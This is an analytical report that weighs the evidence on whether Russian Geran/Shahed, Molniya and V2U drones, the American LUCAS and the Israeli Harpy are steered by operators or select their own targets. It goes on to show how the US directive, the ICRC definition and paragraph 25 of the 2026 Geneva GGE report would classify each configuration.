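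The number of pilots also makes it unlikely that every drone is controlled live. Beskrestnov counted about 40 pilots among the Alabuga staff working on mesh control. Russia launches about 5,000 Gerans a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*. That averages about four drones per pilot per day, but Russia launches them in waves. Kyiv Independent's *How Russia modified Iran's Shahed-136 drones* (2025) reports that Russia sent 728 Shahed-type drones on 9 July 2025. Forty pilots would have had about 18 each, many of them in the air at once. Russia may have trained more pilots since, and some may work outside Alabuga, so this calculation can't show what share of the drones is controlled live.

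Cost is a weaker argument against equipping the drones for in-flight control. The Chinese mesh radios sell for $2,000 to $12,000, according to Texty, while a whole Geran-2 costs about $70,000 by the Ukrainian estimate in Luftlage. A good camera adds thousands of dollars more. The added expense is noticeable for a weapon whose main advantage is its low price, but it isn't prohibitive when the target is valuable.

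Counting from the ground is also difficult. Ihnat told RBC-Ukraine that drones that look identical outside can differ inside, so specialists have to take apart the ones that survive. The surviving drones may not be typical of those that got through.

The share of drones that operators steer must vary with distance. Operators might steer many of the drones over Kyiv on a given day, but a drone that crosses into western Ukraine is beyond the reach of any relay chain documented in public sources. Even with a camera and a radio, it may finish its flight on stored coordinates.

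### LUCAS and the satellite link

The American Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, is a one-way attack drone that copies the general design of the Shahed-136. It can carry a Starlink Mini terminal, which connects it to SpaceX's satellites. Luftlage describes this connection as fast and effectively unlimited in range. An operator could in principle watch the video and change the target as easily when the drone is 1,000 km away as when it is 100 km away, with no relay drones nearby.

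Russia wanted the same advantage. Ukrainian media reported a downed Geran with a Starlink terminal in September 2024, according to CSIS, but Russia never made the terminals standard equipment. In early February 2026, SpaceX blocked the unauthorised terminals that Russian forces were using. Texty presents the mesh radios as a response to that block, but the radios had appeared on Gerans by mid-2025, so the block can at most have sped up a change that was already under way.

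Satellite terminals suitable for drones cost little more than $400, far less than the mesh radios, but the company that runs the satellites can cut the connection, whereas Russia controls its own relays. Ukraine's long-range drones, by contrast, generally have no live control and can hit only static targets, according to TWZ's *Russian Oil Tanker Struck In Aerial Attack Hundreds Of Miles From Ukraine*.

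CSIS reports that the United States first used LUCAS in Operation Epic Fury. Neither CSIS nor Luftlage says how often LUCAS operators changed a target in flight, and a terminal on the airframe shows only that they could. When a LUCAS flies a stored route to fixed coordinates, people have the same role as they do with a basic Geran-2.

### Adaptability and autonomy are separate scales

Unlike the original, a Geran under live control can wait, chase a train or switch targets. A person makes those choices, although the drone may look more autonomous to someone on the ground.

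Adaptability is how much an attack can change after launch in response to new information. Autonomy in targeting is how much of the target selection happens without a person. A weapon can be highly adaptable with little autonomy in targeting, or the reverse.

| | A person chooses the specific target | The weapon finds its own target |
|---|---|---|
| **Little can change after launch or placement** | Preprogrammed Geran-2 | Landmine |
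| **Much can change** | Geran under live video control | Harpy |

The Harpy and the live-controlled Geran can both respond to events during flight, but the Harpy's software does so by itself. If a launcher drives away, the Geran's operator has to notice and steer the drone after it.

A live link can reduce a drone's autonomy in navigation. The basic Geran-2 flies for hours without anyone controlling it, while an operator may fly the newer version manually for the last part of the route.

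Retargeting also lets a person make the final decision closer to the time of impact. Without it, planners make their last choice at least five hours before a Geran-2 reaches the hypothetical substation 900 km away. With a working video link, an operator could still change the target seconds before the explosion. If a bus has stopped beside the transformer, the operator may see it and turn the drone away, which is relevant to the legal duty to cancel some attacks.

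Late human control creates an opportunity for judgement, but whether it leads to restraint depends on the people using it and their orders. An operator who sees a bus over the link can turn the drone away, but the same picture would help someone who wanted to hit the bus.

### When the operator sees little or has too many drones

Poor video weakens the claim that later choices are better. Delay grows with distance and the number of relays, which makes the link less suitable for manually aiming at fast targets, according to dev.ua's *Russia has increased the control range of drones to 175 km*. A drone diving at 500 km/h covers about 140 metres in a second. If the picture arrives one second late, the operator sees the street from 140 metres further back, and the correction also takes time to reach the drone.

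KI Insights considers the delay tolerable for Russia because it uses these drones mainly against stationary targets such as railway and fuel facilities. The delay may matter little for hitting a fuel tank, but people beside the tank might not show up at all in a blurred picture. The planners may have had a sharp satellite image that was 12 hours old, while the operator has a fresh one that shows only the outline of a building, so neither can be sure who is there. Bad video leaves the operator less informed, but a person still makes the choice unless software takes over part of the aiming.

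An operator who controls several drones faces a similar problem with time. Suppose one operator is responsible for eight drones due to arrive within ten minutes. That leaves 75 seconds for each, including the time it takes to switch screens and work out what the camera shows. If the operator attends to only three, the other five strike the places that planners chose before launch, without a human decision near the end, even though they also have a data link.

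Some drones need little attention. In the attack on Beskrestnov's home, two of the four drones served as relays, so the group didn't necessarily need four pilots steering at once. The number of drones in a network is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks people are supervising. An army short of pilots could also let software propose targets and ask the operator only to approve them. A person would still be involved in each strike, but the software would influence which targets were chosen.

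### What happens when the link fails?

Mesh networks are hard to disrupt because, as Euromaidan Press notes, the remaining drones can still pass messages when a few are jammed. Jamming satellite navigation also doesn't help much if a pilot is steering by hand. But links do fail, as Beskrestnov said they did over Kyiv on 2 December 2026.

A Geran's behaviour after it loses its link matters more for its autonomy than its behaviour while the link works. According to Beskrestnov, a drone that loses its satellite, radio and optical guidance still heads for its set point, which suggests that people have chosen the place it will hit. But he is a single source, the behaviour may differ between versions, and he doesn't say which set point the drone heads for if the operator has already changed the target.

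Suppose an operator sees the bus at the substation and diverts the drone to a fuel depot, and then the link fails. If the drone's computer stored the new coordinates, the drone flies to the depot, as the operator intended. If it falls back on the original route, it returns to the substation and attacks. The drone doesn't select a target in either case, but in the second it carries out an attack that the operator had called off.

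A designer could also program the drone to crash in an empty area if it loses its link to the operator, or to search for a target itself. In the second case, jamming would turn a weapon under close human control into one that chooses its own target, perhaps within a second and without anyone on the ground noticing. Footage of a successful live-controlled strike can't rule out this design, because it shows only what the drone does while an operator is connected.

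## Do any long-range attack drones choose their own targets?

At least one long-range attack drone, the Israeli Harpy, chooses its own targets. It searches an area for radar signals and dives at a radar that nobody picked out beforehand. It is much less certain whether any Geran can do the same with a camera. Journalists often credit Gerans with "AI targeting", but they use the phrase for four different functions, and only one of them lets software find a target that no person has chosen.

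### Four functions behind one phrase

The simplest is navigation by camera, which helps a drone reach the coordinates people entered but doesn't change them. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of autonomous guidance in Russian weapons, traces the technique to the Tomahawk cruise missiles of the 1980s. Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile uses a unit for this that weighs about 20 kg and runs on an Intel i386 processor. A computer board the size of a credit card can now do the same job, so even cheap drones can carry one.

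A drone can also carry a stored picture of the target itself. Planners choose a transformer at the hypothetical substation and load an image of it. Near the end of the flight, the software searches the camera's view for that transformer and steers the drone towards it. A drone that arrives 170 metres off course could therefore still hit the transformer instead of the street behind it. The software may match the image to the wrong transformer if another looks similar, but people have already chosen the intended target.

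With lock-on, an operator picks the target during the flight, and the software keeps the drone aimed at it even if the link to the operator fails. According to Bondar (2026), in the CSIS report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the software on the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without recognising whether it is a tank or a bus.

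Area search is the only one of the four functions that amounts to onboard target selection, because the software can attack an object that no one has seen or knows exists.

| Function | What people choose | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Camera navigation | Coordinates | Works out the drone's position |
| Picture matching | A specific object, before launch | Finds that object and steers towards it |
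| Lock-on | A specific object, during the flight | Keeps the drone aimed at it |
| Area search | An area and a target profile | Finds an object that fits and attacks it |

Picture matching gradually becomes area search as the stored description gets less specific. An image of one transformer, seen from the planned direction, should match only one object. Software trained on images of thousands of transformers may find a dozen at the same site, and the software then determines which one the drone hits.

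The Harpy, whose crew set only an area and the radar frequencies, is the established example of an area search. Radars suit this kind of search unusually well because they broadcast a measurable signal. Few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, whereas many look like a military lorry from above. However, the drone cannot determine from the signal who is standing next to the antenna. The Harpy is proof that a long-range drone can select its own target, but it is little evidence of how well a drone could do so with a camera.

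### The V2U and its missing modem

The best public evidence for target selection by camera comes from drones that fly tens of kilometres rather than hundreds. One is Russia's V2U, which carries a warhead of up to 3 kg. Bondar puts its range at 40 to 60 km, or more than 100 km with a petrol engine, and says Russia has "likely" used it in combat as a fully autonomous weapon.

Bondar bases her judgement on the V2U's components and behaviour. Technicians who examined the drone found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that can run AI software. The drone's software reportedly includes YOLOv5, a widely used neural network that detects objects in images. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems for the mobile phone network, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other link to an operator. Bondar also cites a report that in May 2025 seven V2Us detected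 a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned mission, circled, and then attacked together.

The May attack is the most striking part of the case, but an operator may have redirected the seven drones, since V2Us still carried modems in June and July. The drones without modems came months after the attack, and Bondar doesn't tie them to a particular strike. She also suggests that V2Us recognise each other by markings on their wings, but says she cannot confirm this.

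The missing modem does not by itself show that a drone chooses its own targets. The original Geran-2 had no data link either, and people choose its exact target before launch. The missing modem and the reported software together support Bondar's judgement. A drone that only flies to stored coordinates has little use for a program that detects vehicles and people, and without a link it cannot show the detections to an operator. "Likely" therefore seems about right for the later V2Us.

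### The Molniya strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. People had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, Kramer reported (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, The New York Times, 2026). According to Ukrainian officers and drone experts, the drone then chose its exact target itself, most likely the propane tanks.

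The Molniya is another short-range drone. Bondar gives a range of 30 to 40 km for the first version and up to 80 km for the second. The ordinary versions have lock-on, so the model's name alone doesn't show whether a particular drone picks its own target.

The evidence is strongest for the Zaporizhzhia case. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They contained Jetson Orin modules, which Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that Russia had not encrypted the module, so they could see the terrain images used to keep the drone on course and read code showing which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

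sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reported other cases in the same region in late June, when Ukrainian interceptors brought down Molniyas with "artificial intelligence elements". Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's report, adds that Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

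Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the newspaper's article. The reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode. A forensic team examined debris from the deadly strike, but the published account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, and the newspaper doesn't claim to have checked it.

The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Kramer both place the explosion near the petrol station. The drone hit a wall on the way, so the point of impact also doesn't show which tank its software had selected, or whether it had selected one yet.

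"Guided entirely by AI" is therefore an exaggeration. People chose the petrol station and probably let the software choose an object there. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the weapon to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Choosing the station greatly narrowed the search, but a petrol station may have several tanks, and the people who launched the drone didn't need to know where each one stood.

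### What can wreckage prove?

The same Jetson module can compare terrain images, follow an object that an operator has marked or search for propane tanks. Bondar told Kramer that the module was "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. It is good evidence of an experiment, but without its software, we can't tell which of these jobs it did.

Readable code is better evidence, because it shows what the designers intended. Terrain images suggest that the software is used for navigation, while a list of object types suggests that it recognises objects. Software that recognises objects doesn't necessarily select targets, since it may only draw a box around a lorry for an operator to approve. Investigators therefore need to find out whether the program waits for a person before it passes the object's position to the flight controller. If it passes the position on without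 waiting, the drone can select its own target.

A missing radio suggests that no operator was involved after launch. This evidence is strongest when the drone landed intact, since an explosion can destroy an antenna or throw it out of the search area. But an intact drone is one that failed, and it may have had different equipment or older software than the drones that exploded.

None of this shows what happened in a particular strike. A drone with an area-search program may have attacked fixed coordinates because its operators switched the program off, or because its software recognised nothing in the camera's images. The most direct evidence would be a record in the drone's memory of what it detected, when, and how it steered in response. The published accounts of the V2U and the Zaporizhzhia strike don't mention such a record.

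Video from outside the drone is a poor substitute. The Lancet is a Russian loitering munition with software for the final approach, and its manufacturer, Zala, credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones. According to Bondar, Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such attack told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person's steering than software's. Photographs of damaged buildings are even weaker evidence because they don't show the drone's final approach.

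### What did Ukrainian officials say in June 2026?

Several reports that Shaheds would soon select their own targets go back to one Telegram post. Beskrestnov, then advising Ukraine's defence minister, published it on 24 June 2026. The post, which OBOZ.UA's *Виникають дискусії* (2026) quotes at length, is more cautious than some of the coverage.

Beskrestnov distinguished between recognising targets in an image, choosing one with AI and steering the drone to it automatically. He considered recognition ordinary, since many expensive Chinese cameras can highlight an object and keep it in view. A video with boxes around vehicles may therefore show only this camera feature.

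He was much more cautious about target selection. He wrote that strike drones would soon rank targets, choose one and decide to attack, but that such systems on both sides were only going through "the first stages" of combat trials. He didn't say that a Geran was among them. He may have had in mind, among others, the Molniyas that Ukraine says Russia had been testing since May, which killed three people twelve days after his post.

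Beskrestnov explained that automatic steering was technically possible on a Shahed, but harder than on some other drones because a Shahed has wings. He said the flight controller would have to support it and the video link would have to be stable, because "it is the operator who indicates the target". He was describing lock-on, in which the drone steers itself to a target the operator has chosen. OBOZ.UA wrote that, on the Russian versions, the camera could fix on a target but a person still had to guide the drone to it.

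Five days later, Huỳnh (2026) reported on the post in *Bước tiến hóa của UAV Nga*, an article for the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên whose headline translates roughly as "The evolution of Russian drones: AI selects attack targets". The article quotes Beskrestnov's remark about early trials and presents AI selection as the next step, though the headline alone suggests that Gerans already choose their own targets.

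### What have investigators found in the Gerans?

Ukraine's Defence Intelligence, which takes captured Gerans apart and publishes lists of their parts, found a Jetson in a Geran-2 in 2025. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, wrote that the computer was "believed to enable" target recognition and automatic steering in the final approach, but also reported upgrades to the drone's video streaming. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first Shahed with a camera, an AI module and radio control to 19 June 2025. An operator was presumably meant to watch the video, and the Jetson may have helped them recognise targets or lock on to them. It is therefore weaker evidence of onboard target selection than a Jetson in a drone without a radio.

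Some observers were cautious at the time. Respublica wrote that the Jetson and an infrared camera pointed to experiments with visual navigation or automatic recognition, but did not mean that Russia had mastered real-time AI targeting. Stepanenko (2025) titled her report for the Institute for the Study of War *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, she explained that an operator still had to determine a Russian drone's target, which the drone could then pursue.

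Beskrestnov reported a version of the Geran-4 with machine vision called "Geran-Siker", apparently from the English word "seeker". According to thepublic.info's *Russia is deploying new ‘Geran-Siker’ drones*, Defence Intelligence lists a Chinese mesh modem, a flight controller and navigation modules among the Geran-4's parts, but does not use the name "Siker" or specifically confirm automatic guidance. The modem would also let an operator take part. Frontliner writes that the Geran-4 "detects and strikes targets on its own", which goes well beyond what the parts list supports.

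A new Geran-4 variant that appeared in autumn 2026 has a high-precision magnetometer and an inertial module, according to *ГУР обнародовало данные о новой модификации российской «Герани-4»* (Центр журналистских расследований, 2026). A magnetometer measures the Earth's magnetic field, so it can serve as a compass, but neither it nor the inertial module can recognise a target such as a substation or a car.

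The first Geran-5 contained a Raspberry Pi, a cheap general-purpose computer. Euromaidan Press' *Russia unleashes its Geran-5 air defense killer on Ukraine* calls it a "tracker", which suggests that it had something to do with the drone's position. In November 2026, Defence Intelligence found 93 foreign-made electronic components in a newer version, the K5-K, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*. The number of foreign components has no bearing on whether the drone chooses its own target.

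### The Molfar study and the Susanin module

Molfar published its study in late November 2026 with the Ukrainian technology outlet AIN. In the introduction, Molfar writes that Ukrainian intelligence has reported drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose objects to attack. The technical part makes a weaker claim, that "one single step" separates existing systems from weapons that can find and attack targets in a given area without human involvement. Molfar argues that Russia already has everything it needs to take this step, including the hardware and software.

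The two statements are consistent only if the introduction refers to a few trial weapons such as the Molniyas, because the step could not still be in the future if long-range drones in general had already taken it.

The most specific claim is about Susanin, the camera navigation module. Molfar places it in the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and the Molniya, and compares its computing power to that of a Raspberry Pi 4. Hardware of this class can navigate by camera and keep a drone on an object that an operator has picked. Molfar points to stronger computers, such as the Jetson Orin, for detecting and classifying possible targets. By Molfar's account, a Susanin in the wreckage is therefore evidence of navigation and perhaps of lock-on. The drone might still have searched an area for targets, since a small board can run simple recognition software, but the module doesn't prove that it did.

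Molfar is more persuasive about Russia's motives. A drone that finds its own targets could hit moving ones deep inside Ukraine without satellites or a chain of relay drones. Molfar also argues that even a 25% error rate would not deter Russia, because the drones are cheap and numerous. Accepting that rate makes military sense only for an attacker who cares little about what the drones hit by mistake.

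The study also describes the work of Dmitry Gavrilov of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, who spoke in 2022 about cameras for drones and navigation without GPS, and later appeared among the inventors on patents for recognising military equipment and finding objects in images. The patents show that Russian researchers have worked on the necessary methods, but not that the factory at Alabuga installed them.

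### The December claim about the Geran-5

The day after the attack on Kyiv of 2 December 2026, the military analyst Oleh Katkov made the boldest recent claim about a long-range drone. He said in 24 Канал's *Орієнтуються без GPS і полюють на цивільних* that the Geran-5 flies to a set area, compares what it detects with a database of targets and attacks by itself. He also said that Russia trains its AI to recognise public transport and cars, and 24 Канал presented this as the reason for hits near the opera house and a shopping centre.

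If Katkov is right, the Geran-5 performs an area search over a city. But he attributed the point about autonomous systems to Beskrestnov, whose published remarks on the attack don't mention a search for cars. Katkov may have information of his own, but the article cites only "available data" as evidence of the training on vehicles and doesn't describe any recovered code.

The pattern of hits is weak evidence, because central Kyiv is full of cars and buses and a drone that came down there by accident would probably land near some of them. Katkov also names Susanin as the AI module, but Molfar's account of its hardware fits navigation better than a search for targets. His claim is possible and serious enough to investigate, but there is less evidence for it than for the claim about the Molniya, where officials reported reading "propane tanks" in the code.

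### Do Ukrainian long-range drones select targets?

Ukraine's long-range drones usually attack refineries and other fixed sites that people have chosen in advance. Katkov says that Ukraine began work on visual navigation in 2023 and concentrates on distinctive military or industrial objects. This description fits a drone that uses a stored image to find one preselected refinery tower. It also fits a drone that can attack any tower that looks similar, which is closer to the Molniya at the petrol station.

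A drone described as "autonomous" does not necessarily choose its own targets. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that the Ukrainian military uses "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems", so an official may call a drone autonomous simply because nobody is on board. The report also concluded that AI assisted with some functions at the time, but that true autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield.

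Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza. Meduza adds that nobody had reported deaths from these attacks. Crimea lies tens to hundreds of kilometres behind the front, so some of these drones may have flown a long way. But without knowing their model or range, we can't count the tests as evidence about Ukraine's long-range drones in particular.

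In an older account of fighting near the front, the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist that Ukraine had once sent drones into a designated area near Bakhmut, where they lost contact with their operators, searched for targets and attacked by themselves. InternetUA's *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (2026) retells the story, dating it to about two years earlier but also to Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. Kokhanovskyi says that people later found destroyed vehicles and dead soldiers there. Something else could have hit them, however, and a developer has an interest in reporting a successful test.

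In another short-range test, in September 2026, a human drew an area and the drone picked a target inside it, which is the simplest form of area search. The person decides where the drone may attack, and how much that limits the software depends on the size of the area and what is in it. The drone has little chance of picking the wrong target in an empty training ground, but a town could contain thousands of objects that resemble the intended one.

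### How strong is the evidence for long-range drones?

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Harpy selects radars by itself | Established | This is the weapon's documented function |
| Some Gerans navigate by camera | Well supported | Several reports describe the modules and their use |
| Some Gerans lock on to an object an operator picked | Plausible | They have cameras and video links, and smaller Russian drones already do it |
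| Some Gerans match a picture of a preselected target | Plausible | The hardware is adequate, but no public find separates this from navigation |
| Some Gerans search an area and select a target | Unproven | Russia has the means and a motive, but nobody has published the code or tied it to a strike |
| Ukrainian long-range drones select their own targets | Unproven | Officials describe tests, but not the drones' model or range |

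The claim that some long-range attack drones choose their own targets is unproven, but it may be true. Russia has probably already put target-selection software in the V2U and the Molniya, and Molfar notes that such systems can be moved from one type of aircraft to another. A Geran-5 has more room for a computer than a foam drone does, and a Jetson costs only a few hundred dollars. Russia could therefore move quickly from short-range trials to a long-range weapon, and the first Geran to choose its own targets might look the same from the ground as the others.

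## Which of these drones count as autonomous weapons under existing definitions?

A basic Geran-2 that flies to stored coordinates is not an autonomous weapon under any of the three main definitions, while a drone that searches an area and attacks whatever fits a target profile is one under all three. The definitions differ over drones in between, such as a Geran whose crew has switched off its recognition software. Nobody has yet proved that a Geran can pick its own target, so some of these classifications apply only if the drone has a particular function.

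The definitions come from the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the UN body in Geneva that has discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). None is binding under international law. The US definition is internal policy, so it applies to LUCAS but not to Iranian or Russian drones.

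### The US directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage ...". This includes systems that an operator monitors and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

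A LUCAS that flies for hours without any contact is semi-autonomous if a person selected its target before launch. The software on a semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify possible targets, show them to an operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and steer the final approach, as long as the operator decides which ones to attack. "Fire and forget" weapons are also semi-autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes them as using autonomous functions against "human-identified targets".

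The original 2012 directive used the term "human operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon, according to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*. The 2023 version uses only "operator", but this makes little difference because the directive defines an operator as a person, as the international lawyer Sari (2026) notes. Another machine therefore can't count as the operator who selects targets.

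The 2023 text may soon be replaced. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the latest version. On 5 June, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse the existing categories. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 definitions are the latest available.

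### The Red Cross definition

In its 2021 position, the ICRC described autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". It explained that once a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a generalised target profile. The user therefore doesn't know exactly which object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

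The explanation is more useful than the short formula because it focuses on what triggers the strike. A Geran-2 dives because it has reached its stored coordinates, and a Harpy dives because it has detected a radar. A jammed Geran-2 may also hit something unexpected, but not because a sensor matched a target.

Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) makes nearly the same distinction, separating weapons that apply force based on sensor inputs from weapons that apply it at a specific location and time set by a person. The basic Shahed-136 belongs in the second group, which is hard to reconcile with Connolly's statement about it on behalf of the same campaign.

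### Paragraph 25 of the Geneva report

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, although the meeting ran into the early hours of the next day, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Russia, which builds the Gerans, welcomed the consensus a week later, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

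Paragraph 25 of the report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), also by Sari, quotes these opening words of the paragraph.

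Delegates were still changing the wording in the last week. An earlier version, which Sari quotes in the legal study, described components as "functionally integrated", while the adopted text has them "operating together". The earlier version also used "can" instead of "is capable of" and "a human" instead of "a human being", and it did not mention loss of life. On 3 September the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft of the report but asked delegates to leave paragraph 25 alone because it might still change, according to the transcript of that day's meeting of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

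The characterisation's words about loss of life do not exclude a drone that hits an empty building if its warhead could kill someone. This matters because Russia sends many Gerans at substations and fuel depots, where an attack may kill nobody. South Korea had proposed adding "lethal force" or a reference to causing death. New Zealand replied that any such wording should refer to what the weapon can do, because a particular strike may only injure people or destroy objects. Panama objected that the law also protects civilians against injury and protects civilian objects. A few hours before adoption, the Chair settled the point by recording that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, including the manner of engagement.

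### Does a weapon have to identify its target?

Under the American and Red Cross definitions, an autonomous weapon selects targets and engages or applies force to them. Human Rights Watch and ASIL Insights (2025), a series of short articles on international law, describe autonomous weapons the same way. Paragraph 25 also includes "identifying" targets.

The Chair's 2024 draft used "identify and/or select", so a weapon that did only one of these would have qualified if it also engaged the target. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, uses "identify, select, and engage" instead. The adopted version also joins the three verbs with "and", which on its face means a weapon must be capable of all three.

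Suppose an operator watches video from a Geran and marks twelve lorries as military, and the drone's software then chooses which of the twelve to hit. Under the 2024 wording, that choice would have been enough to make the drone an autonomous weapon. Under the adopted wording, it probably isn't one, because a person identified the lorries. It probably isn't one under the US directive either, because the operator selected the twelve lorries as a group.

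The verb "identify" in the UN text could also exclude some crude weapons. A drone that dives at the strongest heat source below it detects and attacks something, but its maker could argue that it never identifies anything, because it can't tell a tank from a bonfire. It would be odd to exclude a weapon for being that primitive, and most delegates would probably treat any comparison with a target profile as identification. The ICRC's definition avoids the problem and clearly covers this drone, since its sensor triggers the strike.

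The Harpy can't be excluded on those grounds, because its software compares radar signals with stored frequencies, which is identification in the ordinary sense of the word. Nigeria supported the three verbs because it thought they captured the critical functions of an autonomous weapon, though others might worry about them for the same reason.

### Targets people describe and targets people choose

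All autonomous weapons attack targets that people have described in advance. For example, the Harpy's crew enters the radar frequencies for the weapon to seek, and somebody trained the software in the Zaporizhzhia Molniyas to recognise propane tanks. If describing a target counted as choosing it, no weapon would be autonomous.

Under subparagraph (a) of paragraph 25, a weapon can still fall within the characterisation if people have determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof", but not if they have determined a specific target or a "specific group of targets". German diplomats had fire-and-forget weapons in mind when they discussed this exception.

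The exception caused some of the sharpest disagreement in the final week, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) meeting on 31 August. Part of the disagreement was about word order. The ICRC wanted "group of specific targets" instead of "specific group of targets", and Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh agreed. Bangladesh's delegate explained that a "specific group" might be a broad category in which the weapon finds individual targets for itself, whereas in a "group of specific targets" a person has determined every member. Spain and South Korea thought the extra "specific" added little or nothing.

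The hypothetical substation might have a dozen transformers. The ICRC's word order would require planners to pick out each one, while the Chair's would let them pick the twelve as a group and have the drone's software choose one.

The US directive and the ICRC's definition can classify the same weapon differently. The American Army Tactical Missile System, for example, was designed to carry six anti-armour submunitions up to 190 miles, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. An operator would have chosen a group of armoured vehicles, and each submunition would then have searched for and attacked its own vehicle. The weapon is semi-autonomous under the US directive because the operator selects the group, but it looks autonomous under the ICRC's definition because sensor data determine which vehicle each submunition hits. The two classifications would also differ for a swarm of Gerans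 sent at a column of tanks in the same way.

The Chair kept his word order but recorded an understanding that limits its meaning, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they set only a category or class, and the weapon determines which objects in it to attack, the exception doesn't apply. The transformers at a particular substation could therefore be a specific group, but transformers near Kyiv are a class.

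The Molniya that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is close to the line between a specific group of targets and a class. If its planners knew about the station's tanks and wanted to hit any one of them, they could argue that they had determined a specific group. If they loaded a general list of objects worth attacking and sent the drone to the station to find one, they had set only a class. The published account of the code fits a general list better, because it describes several kinds of object the software could recognise. On that reading, the drone was an autonomous weapon under the Chair's understanding. It was one under the ICRC's definition in either case.

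The other disagreement was about the time between the human decision and the attack. Ireland pointed out that the longer a weapon operates, and the farther it travels, the less an operator can rely on the original assessment of the target, and it called the exception a loophole. Brazil proposed adding words to tie the human decision to the moment and circumstances of the attack, and Germany, Ireland, New Zealand and others showed interest. The understandings the Chair recorded on 4 September don't include this condition.

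Brazil's idea suits long-range drones because a mobile target may be gone by the time they arrive. However, adding a time condition to the exception would not by itself make a preprogrammed Geran-2 an autonomous weapon. That drone can't identify or select targets, so the opening words of paragraph 25 don't cover it and the exception is irrelevant. The condition would matter for a drone that uses a camera to find a specific launcher that people chose hours earlier.

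### Capability instead of purpose

Some delegations wanted paragraph 25 to cover only systems designed to select and attack targets without human intervention. Ireland opposed the words "designed to" as another loophole. The Chair recorded that the group had considered but not adopted proposals about a weapon's purpose or primary function. In his words, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing."

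This makes the Geran's original design irrelevant. Russia could take a drone that flies to coordinates, add a camera for navigation, and later install software that also searches for vehicles. Its engineers might still describe it as a drone for fixed targets, and most crews might use it that way. Under the Chair's understanding, it would become a lethal autonomous weapon system when the new software gave it the required capability.

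The semi-autonomous category in the US directive depends on what a weapon "is intended to" do. Two armies could therefore classify identical drones differently if only one intended to use the search function. Intentions are also hard for outsiders to check, because a Ukrainian technician who recovers an intact drone can examine its software but not the plans of the people who launched it.

The consensus on paragraph 25 was also loose. The Chair called the paragraph a working characterisation. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the paragraph is descriptive and doesn't prejudge future understandings, citing subparagraph (c). States could still adopt different wording in a later treaty.

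### The five configurations

The table shows how the definitions apply to the five ways of using a long-range drone, assuming that each drone can do only what its row describes.

| Configuration | US directive | ICRC | GGE, paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed coordinates, planned route | Semi-autonomous: a person selected the target | Not autonomous: arrival at the coordinates triggers the strike | Not autonomous: the drone can't identify or select a target |
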